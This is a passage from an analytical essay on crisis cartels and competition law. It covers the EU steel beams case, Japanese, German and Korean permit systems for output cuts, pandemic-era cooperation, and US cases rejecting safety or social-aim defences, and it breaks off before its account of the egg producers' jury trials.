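During the crisis, Europe's steel association, Eurofer, set up committees for individual products. They helped the Commission manage the crisis and gave producers a place to discuss imports and market trends. One of them, the Poutrelles Committee, dealt with steel beams used in construction. Its members kept meeting after June 1988, including nine times in 1989.

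In January 1991 European Commission inspectors searched the offices of several companies. According to the *Commission Decision of 16 February 1994*, they found that the producers had repeatedly met and agreed target prices for the coming quarter, by country and type of beam. The producers had also exchanged information on each company's orders, at least weekly from early 1989, and questioned companies that sold more than usual in another producer's market.

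By 19 July 1988, less than three weeks after the official quotas ended, the companies had replaced them with a voluntary system. Each sent its planned deliveries to the chairman of Eurofer's committee of commercial directors, who circulated the figures and could suggest changes. The chairman treated the resulting figures as limits, and companies that ignored them were asked to respect the traditional pattern of trade. In September 1989 the producers divided deliveries to France for the following quarter. Unimétal, the main French producer, set the total and its own share, which left about 33,000 tonnes a month for the other members.

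The cartel continued after both the official permission to limit output and the crisis that had justified it were over. The Commission found that beam producers enjoyed "very favourable market conditions" from mid-1988 to the end of 1990, and Community production rose from 6.5 million tonnes in 1986 to 8 million in 1990.

The delivery system was not especially effective at holding companies to their old shares, and the Commission accepted that it had only limited success. Three companies delivered substantially more to France than they had announced, and British Steel doubled its total deliveries within the Community between 1986 and 1989. However, the minutes often recorded that the agreed price increases had gone through.

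The Commission found that seventeen companies and Eurofer had broken Article 65, and fined fourteen of the companies a total of more than 104 million ecus, the Community's unit of account before the euro. British Steel received the largest fine, 32 million ecus. Some of the conduct went back to at least 1984, but the fines covered only the period after the quotas ended.

### Had the Commission encouraged it?

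The companies said that the Commission had been involved in their discussions, and the claim had some basis. For two years after the quotas ended, the Commission collected figures on production and deliveries, and its industry department, DG III, regularly met the companies to discuss the market. To prepare for these meetings, the companies had to meet beforehand and compare their views, including on future prices.

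The Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, ruled on eleven challenges in March 1999 and published *Thyssen Stahl v Commission* as the representative judgment. According to its *Fines upheld in the "Steel Beams" cases* (1999), the court rejected the claim that the Commission had taken part in the cartel. In the British Steel case, which the Court of Justice later reviewed, it reasoned that the companies had hidden their agreements from the Commission and that nobody had shown that the DG III officials knew about the price-fixing.

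The lower court also held that, even if officials had known of the conduct, their knowledge would not have been a defence. Article 65 bound the Commission as well as the companies, so the Commission could not excuse them from it. As in *Socony-Vacuum*, informal encouragement could not replace the approval the law required.

The Commission's conduct did lower the fines. DG III had accepted meetings where companies discussed in general terms where prices were heading, and the Court of First Instance used those meetings as the baseline for measuring the cartel's harm. On that basis, it found that the cartel had done less damage than the Commission claimed. In the parallel case *Preussag Stahl AG v Commission of the European Communities* (1999), it therefore cut the price-fixing part of the fine by 15%. Thyssen's total fine fell by more, from 6.5 million to 4.4 million, partly because the Commission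 had wrongly treated the company as a repeat offender.

Preussag also argued that the industry had struggled to adapt to the end of the quotas. The court answered that the companies had known since at least September 1985 that the system was being phased out. It said the cartel's general aim was to "prevent or distort the return to normal competition". Thyssen lost its final appeal in *Thyssen Stahl AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2003), in which the Court of Justice held that exchanging information can be illegal even in a market with many sellers, if it removes enough uncertainty about how competitors will behave.

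The courts were right to reject the defence, but the official system had made the cartel much easier to run. When the quotas expired, the producers still had committees, a secretariat, standard product categories and a shared idea of each company's normal sales. They were also still exchanging figures on individual orders, as they had since at least 1984.

An authority that lets competitors limit output temporarily could reduce this risk by collecting each company's figures itself and publishing only industry totals. In July 1990, after the Commission had fined a stainless steel cartel, Eurofer told its committees to stop circulating individual companies' figures, but most of the beam producers had resumed the exchange by the end of that year. The authority could also close the industry's committees when the limits end. In steel, the Commission's monitoring gave companies a legitimate reason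 to keep meeting, which made it easier for them to hide the meetings' other purpose.

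## Statutes that permit crisis cartels in Japan, Germany and South Korea

In Japan, companies in a slump could apply under ordinary competition law for permission to limit output, without the formal declaration of crisis that European steelmakers needed. The Antimonopoly Act of 1947, largely designed by American occupation officials, banned almost all cartels. In 1953, a year after the occupation ended, parliament amended it to allow "recession cartels" and "rationalisation cartels". *Cartel and Concentration Trend in Japan* (Iyori, 1973) traces both exemptions to a West German bill of 1951. Japan enacted them before West Germany, which did not pass its own competition act until 1957.

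### Japan's recession cartels

Producers could form a recession cartel if prices had fallen below average production costs, many of them risked going out of business, and they could not solve the problem by cutting costs individually. They could limit production, sales or capacity, but could fix prices only if limiting quantities was impractical. Rationalisation cartels were meant to improve efficiency, technology or quality. Steelmakers used such cartels for years to control how they bought scrap.

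Both types needed approval from Japan's Fair Trade Commission (JFTC). Ohata and Kurosawa write in *Policy transfer and its limits* that the commission often published the members' names, the restrictions and the period they covered. If outsiders objected, it held a public hearing. Cartels were not allowed to try to drive outsiders out of business.

Iyori lists 39 recession cartels that the commission had approved by January 1973, for products including steel, sugar, cameras, tyres and mashed potato flakes. Most ended within a year, and only four limited prices. The cartels mainly restricted production, sales or the use of existing plant, which could help companies through a cyclical slump but did little to reduce structural overcapacity.

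These cartels were a small part of Japan's legal cartels, which numbered 1,079 at their peak in 1966. More than 30 other laws let ministries approve cartels in particular fields, and by 1972 about 80% of legal cartels were among small and medium-sized businesses, including barbers and laundries. About two-thirds of these laws required the JFTC's consent. Roughly half let officials impose restrictions on companies that had not joined, which was not possible for recession cartels.

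The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) also "recommended" production cuts without a specific law authorizing them. Iyori counts 33 such cuts in 1958. Companies that relied on this informal guidance took the same risk as the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*. After the 1973 oil crisis, the JFTC filed a criminal complaint against oil refiners over a secret cartel in which MITI had been involved. Prosecutors charged the companies but not the ministry's officials.

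### Laws for scrapping plant

Slower growth in the 1970s left several of Japan's heavy industries with structural overcapacity. A 1978 law therefore allowed cartels to scrap plant in industries that the government designated as depressed, and a similar law replaced it in 1983. Under the 1983 law, an industry applied to the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which published a restructuring plan and could instruct the companies to form a cartel to carry it out. The industries included aluminium refining, steelmaking in electric furnaces and cement.

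The minister responsible said the 1983 law should be the last of its kind, but a 1987 law led to another round of closures in the cement industry. By then the system was losing support, partly because the United States was complaining about Japan's trade surplus and lenient cartel policy. The JFTC's last recession cartel was in 1989, and parliament abolished the exemptions for recession and rationalisation cartels in July 1999. Ohata and Kurosawa conclude that authorised cartels tended to keep companies in the market, contrary to the policy's aim.

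### The cement closures

The cement industry allows a comparison between agreements to limit output and agreements to close plant, because its companies made the first kind and later the second. Okazaki, Onishi and Wakamori (2018), in *Excess Capacity and Effectiveness of Policy Interventions*, studied plant-level records from 1970 to 1995. In the late 1970s the industry consistently used less than 70% of its capacity. Cement makers formed short recession cartels in 1975, 1977 and 1983. Prices rose temporarily each time, but the cartels did not lead companies to scrap capacity.

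MITI then organised two rounds of closures. In the first, from January 1985 to March 1986, the companies were to scrap 30 million of their 129 million tonnes of annual capacity, but only 5 million tonnes of that was still operating. In the second, from December 1988 to March 1991, they scrapped 10.7 million of the remaining 98 million tonnes, all of it in operation.

The companies negotiated their shares of the first cut with MITI. Chichibu Cement gave up 46.5% of its capacity and Ube Kosan only 3.3%, so the companies agreed on compensation. An owner received 100 yen per tonne of annual capacity for scrapping a working kiln and 50 yen for an idle one. A working kiln that could make 100 tonnes an hour counted as 720,000 tonnes a year, so its owner received 72 million yen for scrapping it.

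Each company paid a percentage of the total equal to the average of its past share of production and its expected share of the remaining capacity. A company with 10% of past production and 6% of remaining capacity, for instance, would pay 8%. Neither share depended on how much cement the company made afterwards, so the scheme, unlike the Irish beef levy, did not make each extra tonne more expensive to produce.

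Prices did not obviously jump during either round. Okazaki and colleagues also estimated markups, the share of the price that exceeds the cost of making one more tonne. In their preferred estimates, markups averaged 23% to 31% and changed by no more than 0.3 percentage points during the closures. The companies met demand by running their remaining plants harder. In the second round, capacity use at these plants was about 6 to 15 percentage points higher than the researchers would otherwise have expected.

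The markup result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers could not observe costs, so they inferred them from prices by assuming the companies competed in the same way throughout the period. Under that assumption, a company's markup depends only on its share of regional sales and on how strongly buyers respond to price. If all the companies had started raising prices together, their shares would have stayed the same, and the method would have recorded higher costs instead of higher markups. The researchers also tried assuming the companies had colluded throughout, but that assumption has the same weakness. The price record is more convincing, although the yen rose sharply after September 1985 and growing imports probably helped hold prices down.

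Okazaki and colleagues also found that the companies tended to scrap capacity at their less productive plants, much as they did in other years. This supports the argument that coordinated closures can remove the right plants. But the estimates for 1985 and 1986 are imprecise. When the researchers measured productivity by output per worker, they could not rule out that the usual pattern had largely disappeared.

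The second round also shows how hard it is to forecast demand, even in an industry that was unusually easy to plan for, with a uniform product, simple technology and detailed data on every plant. A boom had begun in late 1986, two years before MITI authorised the cut. The cement makers ran short of capacity and asked MITI to release them from their obligations, which it did in May 1991.

Some evidence from elsewhere, however, suggests that letting firms coordinate capacity can help them collude. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government temporarily let Aloha and Hawaiian Airlines coordinate capacity. According to a 2010 study by Rene Kamita, which Okazaki and colleagues discuss, the airlines kept prices high during the exemption and for another two and a half years, until a new competitor arrived. Okazaki and colleagues also cite a laboratory experiment in which enforceable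 capacity agreements sped up adjustment but made collusion easier.

### Germany's structural-crisis exemption

West Germany's competition act, which took effect in 1958, generally prohibited cartels but let the Federal Cartel Office permit a "structural crisis cartel" among producers whose sales had fallen because of a lasting change in demand. The agreement had to be necessary to adjust capacity to demand in an orderly way, and the companies had to take account of the wider economy and the public interest.

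These tests excluded temporary slumps. They would probably also have excluded an industry that had built too much capacity, as Irish beef processors had, unless its sales had fallen too. In other emergencies, the economics minister could permit a cartel if overriding reasons of public interest required it.

The Federal Cartel Office rarely granted the structural exemption. In May 1983 it approved one of the few such cartels, formed by makers of steel mesh for reinforcing concrete. The companies agreed to reduce capacity, and for the first two years they could also fix prices and delivery quotas. The office renewed the permission once, and it expired in 1988.

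The steel mesh cartel was vulnerable to imports. In 1989 the European Commission fined fourteen mesh producers from several countries for illegal agreements, some meant to protect the German cartel from foreign competition. German approval of the cartel did not cover those agreements.

Germany abolished the exemption in July 2005, when it aligned its competition act with EU law. A German permit had become much less useful, because it could not protect an agreement that affected trade between member states and breached Article 101. German companies now have to assess their own agreements under conditions modelled on Article 101(3) instead of applying for approval.

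### South Korea's petrochemical restructuring

South Korea has created a new procedure for such approvals. Its petrochemical companies run naphtha crackers, which heat a light oil product until it breaks down into ethylene and other raw materials for plastics. The industry has been losing money since 2021, largely because China has built so many plants.

In August 2025 ten companies signed a voluntary agreement with the South Korean government to cut annual ethylene capacity by between 2.7 million and 3.7 million tonnes, roughly a fifth of the country's total. They did not settle which company would close how much. Financial News' *The Birth of the First Petrochemical Restructuring Case* (2025) reports little progress until November, when Lotte Chemical and HD Hyundai Chemical decided to merge their crackers at Daesan. One would expect this kind of delay in a war of attrition.

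The industry ministry approved the Daesan plan in February 2026 (Argus Media, 2026, *South Korea approves Hyundai Chemical, Lotte merger*). Lotte is to shut its cracker there, which can make 1.1 million tonnes a year (S&P Global, 2026). In July the ministry approved a second plan, at Yeosu, where the producer Yeochun NCC will idle two crackers with a combined capacity of 1.39 million tonnes during a three-year restructuring period. Creditors agreed to lend 450 billion won, and the government offered tax relief and other aid (이, 2026, *여수 석유화학 1호 구조개편 승인…에틸렌 139만톤 감산*).

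Together, the two plans would remove almost 2.5 million tonnes. Another proposed merger, of LG Chem's and GS Caltex's crackers, had stalled by July over how to value their assets (이 2026, *석유화학 구조조정 다시 시동…'여수 1호' 승인 임박*). On 23 November the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, was still urging companies without a final plan to decide before the end of the year (이 2026, *김정관 산업부장관 석유화학업계에 사업재편 연내 마무리 촉구*).

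A special law for the industry took effect on 21 April 2026, and a similar one for steel followed in June. The law firm Shin & Kim, in *사업재편을 위한 공정거래법 특례의 주요 내용 및 시사점* (2026), explains that the minister can approve joint output cuts and several other kinds of cooperation, but only with the consent of the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC). The agreement can go no further than the crisis requires and must bring large restructuring or efficiency benefits. The KFTC has 30 days to respond. If it consents, the minister's approval counts as an exemption under the competition act.

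The law also makes closures easier to plan by letting companies exchange figures on capacity, plant use and profits by product, provided they notify the KFTC 15 days in advance and share no more than necessary. Shin & Kim warn that notification may not guarantee legality, because the law does not set out how the KFTC will review notifications.

Daesan and Yeosu are mergers, so they do not depend on the provision for joint output cuts, but the KFTC still has to review them. Although the government was enthusiastic about restructuring, the KFTC attached conditions when it approved Daesan in August 2026. The merger reduced the number of Korean suppliers of two plastics, low-density polyethylene (LDPE) and ethylene vinyl acetate (EVA), from four to three. BKL's *KFTC Conditionally Approves Daesan Petrochemical Restructuring* (2026) notes that competing producers were already using 95% to 100%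 of their capacity. Buyers of a particular plastic could therefore have few alternatives even when there was too much ethylene capacity.

LDPE producers had also formed a cartel during an earlier period of oversupply. In 2007 the KFTC fined seven of them about 54 billion won for fixing prices from 1994 to 2005.

The KFTC therefore attached conditions for five years. According to 이 (2026), in *석화 구조조정 '대산 1호' 조건부 통과…NCC 통폐합, 경쟁제한 문턱 넘어*, the merged company must keep changes in its domestic prices for the two plastics within the range of changes in its export prices. It must also keep supplying the grades the companies made at the time of the merger, in the quantities Korean customers request. If export prices rose by 4%, for example, the company could not raise domestic prices by 10% just because its customers had nowhere else to go. These conditions protect buyers more directly than a general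 promise that savings will reach them, but the KFTC has to monitor prices and supply throughout.

### China's polysilicon producers

Chinese makers of polysilicon, the purified silicon in most solar panels, have also tried to coordinate cuts, but without a comparable approval procedure. In 2025 leading producers discussed buying and closing about a third of the industry's capacity. In January 2026 China's market regulator called in major producers and their trade association and warned them not to agree on capacity, output, sales or prices.

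China's antimonopoly law exempts agreements that relieve serious overproduction in a downturn, if the companies show that the agreement will not severely restrict competition and that consumers will share the benefits. As in the EU, they must make this case without a prior permit.

The coordination continued after the warning. *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in August eight producers pledged not to sell below costs calculated under a common accounting standard. The pledge is effectively a minimum price if the standard gives every company the same figure, but efficient producers can still undercut the others if each company's limit is based on its own costs. *Chinese polysilicon producers weigh price floor, output cuts amid oversupply* (2026) reports that the eight met privately in October to discuss below-cost sales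 and output cuts.

The government has preferred other methods. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) describes new standards on energy use and cost accounting that are meant to curb below-cost sales and speed up consolidation. In September the regulator let Tongwei, the leading producer, buy a competitor, Lihao, without conditions. *市场监管总局无条件批准通威收购丽豪清能股权案，称支持企业摆脱低水平同质化内卷竞争* (2026), from the financial news site 金融界, reports that the regulator reasoned that plentiful capacity and many competitors would keep the merged company in check. Those constraints will weaken if the government succeeds in reducing capacity.

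### Safeguards in the permit systems

The permit systems in Japan, Germany and South Korea have relied on broadly similar safeguards:

- **Application.** Companies had to describe the agreement and obtain permission before carrying it out.
- **Time limit.** Most Japanese recession cartels ended within a year. The German steel mesh cartel lasted five years, including one renewal.
- **Public approver.** The JFTC and the Federal Cartel Office approved crisis cartels themselves. In South Korea the industry minister approves them, but the KFTC can refuse consent.
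- **Protection of buyers.** A Japanese recession cartel could not unduly harm consumers, and German companies had to consider the public interest. The KFTC's price and supply conditions for the Daesan merger are more specific and easier to check.
- **Power to revoke.** The Japanese and German authorities could withdraw permission if the conditions for it no longer applied, for example because demand had recovered. Withdrawal can end a production quota quickly, but it cannot bring back a plant that the companies have already scrapped.

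## What competition authorities said in the 2008–2009 recession and the pandemic

Japan and Germany had both abolished their permit systems before the 2008–2009 recession, so companies that wanted relief from competition had to ask the authorities to apply the ordinary rules more leniently. American and European officials publicly refused. Neelie Kroes, then the EU's competition commissioner, warned in October 2009 that "today's softness is tomorrow's nightmare". Vitzilaiou quotes this remark and disputes it.

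### The New Deal as a warning

Two new officials at the US Department of Justice explained the American position in May 2009. One was Varney, who ran the Antitrust Division. *Vigorous Antitrust Enforcement in This Challenging Era* (Varney, 2009) drew two lessons from the recovery codes of the 1930s: nothing adequately replaces a competitive market, especially in hard times, and antitrust enforcement must be part of the government's response to a crisis. Varney thought that weak antitrust oversight had contributed to the 2008–2009 crisis, but excluded cartel enforcement from this criticism because the division had kept prosecuting cartels.

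Shapiro (2009), the division's chief economist, argued in *Competition Policy in Distressed Industries* that in a recession, when the whole economy is already producing well below its capacity, a cartel reduces its own industry's output further and damages other industries too. He quoted the economist Harold Hotelling, who complained in 1936 that limits on oil output had eliminated jobs in the oilfields, closed service stations and reduced the use of cars.

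This argument is strong against production quotas but weaker against closing plants that would have stood idle anyway, like the first closure in the five-plant example, which left output unchanged. The history is also less clear than the speeches suggest. Shapiro relied partly on Cole and Ohanian, in whose model the wage bargain attached to the codes did more harm than the collusion. Christina Romer, whom Shapiro also cites, concluded that the recovery act held back the recovery rather than actively reducing output.

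Shapiro said that financial distress "in and of itself, is not an antitrust defense". Companies that want to limit competition because they are losing money must show convincingly that doing so will not harm consumers. He did not expect them to succeed by arguing that they need higher profits to invest, a modern version of the old complaint about ruinous competition. Investors accept the risk of bad years in return for good ones. Suppose a factory returns 15% a year in booms and 3% in slumps, averaging the 9% its investors require. A cartel that raises the slump return to 9% lifts the average to 12%, and buyers pay the difference.

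Shapiro still wanted antitrust officials to distinguish a temporary slump from a lasting decline. American newspapers had been losing revenue for years because of new technology, whereas airlines were suffering from the recession but could expect traffic to grow. The distinction helps officials predict how a merger will affect competition, but Shapiro did not offer it as an excuse for cartels. A 1970 law already let competing local newspapers share printing, distribution and advertising sales if they kept separate newsrooms. When newspapers asked Congress in 2009 for wider immunity for mergers and joint ventures, the Antitrust Division opposed the request.

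### The OECD discussion in 2011

In February 2011 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, discussed crisis cartels at its Global Forum on Competition. According to the OECD, 22 participants sent written contributions, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Greece and Ireland.

The US contribution rejected any special treatment for cartels in a downturn and repeated Varney's account of the New Deal. In fiscal year 2009, at the worst of the recession, the Antitrust Division filed 72 criminal cases and collected more than $1 billion in fines. The Division had noticed no change in the types of cartels companies formed or in their incentives to confess in exchange for leniency.

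The contribution also cited research suggesting that cartels are more likely in bad times. When demand is low, a member gains fewer sales by secretly undercutting the others, so it has less reason to do so. Shapiro had been more cautious, noting that economic theory gives no clear prediction and that researchers can count only the cartels that authorities catch. The division's own observation is also inconclusive, because cartel cases often concern conduct from years earlier.

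The European Commission was as strict at the forum as it had been in the Irish beef case. According to the Competition Authority, the Commission had intervened in that case because companies in several European industries were citing overcapacity or the crisis to justify restrictive agreements.

Authorities disagreed about whether the cause of overcapacity still mattered. The Irish authority said in its June 2011 notice that the distinction between cyclical and structural overcapacity "should no longer be considered relevant", so proving that a surplus was structural would not by itself help companies. According to Smits, the Dutch infrastructure minister told parliament in 2013 that crisis cartels were acceptable only for structural overcapacity, and only if they were necessary, proportionate and good for consumers. The practical difference may be small, since companies in either country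 would have to meet the four conditions of Article 101(3).

Several officials also argued that recessions are useful because they remove the least efficient companies. John Fingleton, who headed the UK's Office of Fair Trading, said so in January 2009. Shapiro quoted him, and the Irish notice repeated his words almost exactly. This argument assumes that the least efficient companies leave first, which the research on declining industries only partly supports. A company with an efficient plant and large debts can fail before one with an old plant and a rich parent company.

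Three countries had to enforce competition law more strictly as a condition of emergency loans. According to Smits, Greece had to make its competition authority more independent, Portugal had to give its regulators more resources, and Ireland had to introduce more credible penalties. The crisis therefore strengthened competition authorities in countries where spending cuts might otherwise have weakened them.

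### The case for more flexibility

In 2010 Kokkoris disagreed with the enforcers about agreed capacity cuts, defending them as a way to close the right plants. The cement study described above later gave this view some support, although a ministry had organised the closures in that case.

Vitzilaiou's argument would cover more than plant closures. She wrote that companies in a typical crisis agreement are trying to share losses so that none of them has to leave the market, and that consumers benefit later from having more competitors. She therefore argued that authorities should examine each agreement's actual effects and, if no better remedy exists, approve it with conditions and regular reviews. Otherwise, she warned, companies would form crisis cartels in secret.

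These two defences conflict. Kokkoris wanted agreements to remove surplus plant, but an agreement that keeps every company in business may preserve it. Vitzilaiou also noted that nobody had compared how well crisis cartels and other government measures work, and thought that authorities should not rule out cartels without such evidence. But the lack of evidence also makes it hard to justify approving one, particularly since EU law requires the companies to prove the benefits.

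Her comparison with mergers is more persuasive. Authorities already predict what will happen to a failing company with and without a merger, and they could try to do the same for a capacity agreement. They would still need a way to stop the companies from using the agreement to coordinate prices.

### What the authorities offered instead

A company that could not pay its fine could ask for a smaller one in both the EU and the United States. The European Commission's fining guidelines require the company to show that the fine would irretrievably endanger its viability and cause its assets to lose all their value.

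French courts disagreed about whether an industry-wide crisis should also lower fines. In January 2010 the Paris appeal court held that the fines on a steel cartel did not sufficiently reflect the crisis. In March 2011 France's highest civil court ruled, in a case about temporary staff agencies, that only an individual company's inability to pay could justify a reduction. Under the second approach, a fine does not fall merely because the cartel formed in a bad year.

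Companies could also merge, but the authorities did not relax their merger rules. A failing-firm defence allows an otherwise harmful merger if the company being bought is failing, no other buyer would do less harm to competition, and the company's assets would leave the market without the deal. Shapiro thought the test already covered the useful cases. If a rival's plant is about to close anyway, a competitor will win some of its customers without buying the plant. A competitor that still pays extra for it probably expects to use it more efficiently.

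Losing money is not enough to qualify a company for the failing-firm defence. Suppose a factory is worth $60 million as a working business and $20 million as scrap, but its owner owes $100 million. The owner will probably go bankrupt, but somebody else will keep the factory running, so its largest competitor cannot use the defence to buy it. This rule protects customers in a normal market. In an industry with lasting overcapacity, it may also preserve the spare plant that a crisis cartel would try to remove.

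American officials were willing to work faster if assets were losing value, but resisted changing the terms of a deal. In 2008 Signature Flight agreed to sell some operations at Indianapolis airport to settle a merger case. A year later it asked for more time, saying the financial crisis had destroyed the market for those operations. The Antitrust Division objected and the court refused, noting that at least two bidders had made offers.

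Governments gave far more help through subsidies, mostly to banks. Jenny, who chaired the OECD's competition committee, explained in *The Economic and Financial Crisis, Regulation and Competition* that banks were a special case because a large bank's failure can bring down other banks, whereas a steelmaker's competitors gain customers when it fails. He therefore thought the economic case for rescuing industrial companies was much weaker, even though the political pressure to save jobs was intense.

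The European Commission has to approve subsidies in the EU, and it often required rescued companies to shrink. The Dutch bank ING, for example, agreed to sell its insurance businesses. An EU decision of December 2010 let governments cover the losses of uncompetitive coal mines only if there was a plan to close them by the end of 2018. The aid had to fall over time, and the government had to recover it if a mine stayed open past its planned closing date. This gave mine owners a reason to close without letting them agree with their competitors on output. Taxpayers bore the cost, but they could see how much they were paying.

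### Medical supplies in 2020

The pandemic created shortages as well as surpluses. Hospitals needed far more masks, gowns and medicines, and suppliers could find and distribute them faster if they worked together. In March 2020 the Department of Justice and the FTC promised to answer requests about cooperation on public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. The department declined to challenge several joint efforts to speed up the production and distribution of protective equipment and medication, according to Singh, who has proposed using the same review procedure for cooperation on AI security.

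In the letters, the department said it would not challenge cooperation, but only if a federal agreement or clear federal policy compelled it and a federal agency supervised it. This test is much like the one the Supreme Court applies to state governments. The letters stated only the department's current intentions, so they did not exempt anyone from the law.

The European Commission acted almost as quickly. On 8 April 2020 it published criteria for cooperation on essential goods. A project had to be necessary to increase output and avoid a shortage, be temporary, and go no further than the shortage required. The same day the Commission gave a written assurance to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers, about a project to supply hospitals. The Commission had generally left companies to judge the legality of their own agreements since it abolished notifications in 2004,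 but in this emergency it accepted that they needed an answer from it before they started.

### Surplus pigs, milk and flowers

American pig farmers, by contrast, had more pigs than they could sell, because outbreaks had closed or slowed slaughterhouses. Pigs that grew too large no longer fitted the processing equipment. The farmers' association asked the Department of Justice whether its members could cooperate with the government in killing the unsold animals. Delrahim (2020) replied a week later, in *National Pork Producers Council Business Review Request Pursuant to COVID-19 Expedited Procedure*, that the department did not intend to object.

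The plan did not necessarily reduce the supply of pork. If farmers have 100,000 pigs ready each week and slaughterhouses can process only 70,000, killing the other 30,000 leaves the same amount of meat for consumers. But it could raise the price farmers receive, because they would be competing to sell fewer pigs to the slaughterhouses. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* had raised prices in much the same way, by removing distress gasoline from the market.

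Delrahim's letter dealt with that risk by letting officials tell farmers where to take their pigs, while each farmer decided alone how many to kill. The programme covered only animals that farmers could no longer sell because of the closures. Delrahim added that the department would have "serious concerns" if meat processors or others coordinated to restrict output.

The EU went further for some farmers. Demand for flowers, milk products and potatoes for chips had fallen when restaurants, shops and events closed. Article 222 of the EU's regulation on farm markets allows the Commission to suspend the ordinary ban on agreements during a severe market imbalance. In spring 2020 the Commission let milk producers plan their output together, and let potato and flower growers jointly withdraw produce from the market, for up to six months. Wine producers received similar permission in July. The agreements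 had to aim strictly at stabilising the sector, and price fixing was not among the permitted measures.

These were crisis cartels in the ordinary sense. They responded to a temporary fall in demand, which is the weakest justification under Article 101(3). They were legal because the EU treaties let legislators decide how far competition rules apply to farming, and legislators had written a special rule for farm crises. The Commission had no such rule for steel, cars or hotels, whose sales also collapsed.

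The legal treatment of cooperation therefore depended mostly on whether it raised or cut supply. Under existing competition law, authorities could approve cooperation that relieved a shortage, because buyers were likely to gain directly. An agreed cut needed separate legal authority, as the milk and flower producers had. Without it, or once the six months were over, farmers who limited supply together would have faced the ordinary prohibition, as the French beef federations had in 2001.

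## When the reason for cutting output is safety or the public good

Milk producers and flower growers limited supply in 2020 because they were losing money. Other competitors have defended limits as a benefit to others, citing the safety of bridge users, the welfare of hens, or the health of people who live near a power station. These agreements are the closest precedents for a joint halt on AI training. American courts refuse to weigh such aims against a loss of competition. European authorities may weigh them, but they want evidence that the buyers who pay for the restriction also gain from it.

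### The engineers' safety defence

The leading American case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its members to compete for a project on price. A client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. If the two could not agree, the client could drop that engineer and approach another, but could never compare two engineers' prices side by side.

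The society said the ban protected the public. An engineer who won a job with a low bid might spend too little time on the design, and the client might not notice until something collapsed. The worry has some basis. Suppose a bridge costs $50 million to build and its design costs $3 million. A bidder who does a fifth less design work can cut the fee by $600,000, which saves the client only about 1.1% of the $53 million total and could make the bridge much less safe.

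The trial judge made no finding on whether bidding would lead to dangerous structures, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that none was needed. Justice Stevens wrote that courts applying the rule of reason consider only a restraint's effect on competition. The society had conceded that effect and argued that it was a good thing, which amounted to disagreeing with the Sherman Act. He also refused to make an exception for dangerous products, because badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all injure people, and such an exception would therefore be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

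The ban was also broader than the safety argument required, since it covered simple projects and expert clients. But Stevens did not base the decision on that, and a narrower ban with the same justification would probably also have failed. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result but thought the majority had left too little room for professional rules that restrict competition and still serve an important purpose.

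Stevens told industries with this kind of argument to take it to Congress, which had already accepted much of it for federal projects. The Brooks Act of 1972 requires federal agencies to choose architects and engineers on their qualifications and negotiate the price afterwards. A buyer may decide that price should come second, and a legislature may decide this for public buyers, but the engineers had made the decision for all their clients.

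The court order also barred the society from stating officially that competitive bidding was unethical. According to *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, the Supreme Court held that this did not violate the First Amendment's protection of speech and association.

### Better lawyers for poor defendants

In 1983 about a hundred private lawyers handled most criminal cases against poor defendants in Washington, D.C. The city paid them $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour out of court. They agreed to take no new cases until the city paid more. Within two weeks the courts were close to breaking down and the city had given in.

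The FTC challenged the boycott, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). The justices were willing to assume that the old fees were unreasonably low and that higher fees had given defendants better lawyers, but they still applied the per se rule. Stevens, again writing for the Court, compared the rule to bans on speeding and on stunt flying over a crowd. Most people who break those bans do no harm, but they can be punished without proof that their own conduct was harmful.

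The lawyers also argued that their refusal to work was protected as lobbying, because they wanted the city to change its rules. The protection did not apply because the harm came from the refusal itself, not from a law they had asked for.

The lawyers also relied on a 1982 decision in which the Court protected black residents of a Mississippi county who boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. Stevens replied that those boycotters sought constitutional rights and no special commercial advantage, whereas the lawyers wanted higher pay. This leaves a little room for an agreement whose members gain nothing from it, but probably not much, because the Mississippi boycotters were customers rather than competing sellers.

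### When a social aim counts as product quality

In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), college athletes challenged the NCAA's limits on what colleges could give them. The NCAA asked for lenient treatment, arguing in part that its rules served education. Justice Gorsuch wrote for a unanimous Court that the justices had regularly refused such a "special dispensation" for restraints with important social objectives beyond competition. He cited the engineers' and trial lawyers' cases.

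The NCAA did better when it argued that customers want amateurism, because some fans prefer college sport for having players who are not professionals. The trial judge partly accepted this. She left the limits on ordinary pay in place but struck down those on education-related benefits, such as scholarships for graduate school and paid internships. The NCAA appealed to restore the limits on education-related benefits and lost.

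The American decision most sympathetic to a social aim is *United States v. Brown University* (1993), from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia. MIT and the eight Ivy League universities had agreed on how much financial aid to offer students admitted to more than one of them. They said this stopped them from bidding for the most sought-after students and left more money for those who could not otherwise afford to come. The appeals court told the trial judge to examine that claim properly, because the agreement might have widened students' choices. The government and MIT then settled. Even in this case, the social aim mattered mainly because it might also have benefited the universities' customers.

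### More room for hens

The same appeals court later heard a case about an animal-welfare certification scheme run by United Egg Producers (UEP), an American trade group. The scheme's rules required more space for each caged hen and forbade "backfilling", which means replacing hens that die before the flock is due for renewal. A producer could label any of its eggs "UEP Certified" only if all of them met the rules.

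Egg buyers said the scheme was a disguised supply cut. They also attacked two practices that had no welfare purpose. The group had recommended slaughtering hens earlier, hatching fewer chicks and making hens moult early, which stops them laying for some weeks. Its members had also jointly exported eggs at a loss, which the buyers said was meant to raise prices at home.

Rose Acre Farms, a large producer, answered that scientists had designed the space rules, that healthier hens lay more eggs, and that nobody had limited how many hens or henhouses a producer could own. Suppose a henhouse holds 100,000 hens and the rules reduce that to 75,000. Each remaining hen would have to lay a third more eggs to make up the difference. If each lays 5% more, the henhouse's output falls by 21%. The buyers' case is therefore strong for the henhouses that already existed. Over several years, it depends on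 how many new ones the producers built, and total egg supply did rise in the period.

### Three juries

The buyers' claims led to three jury trials.

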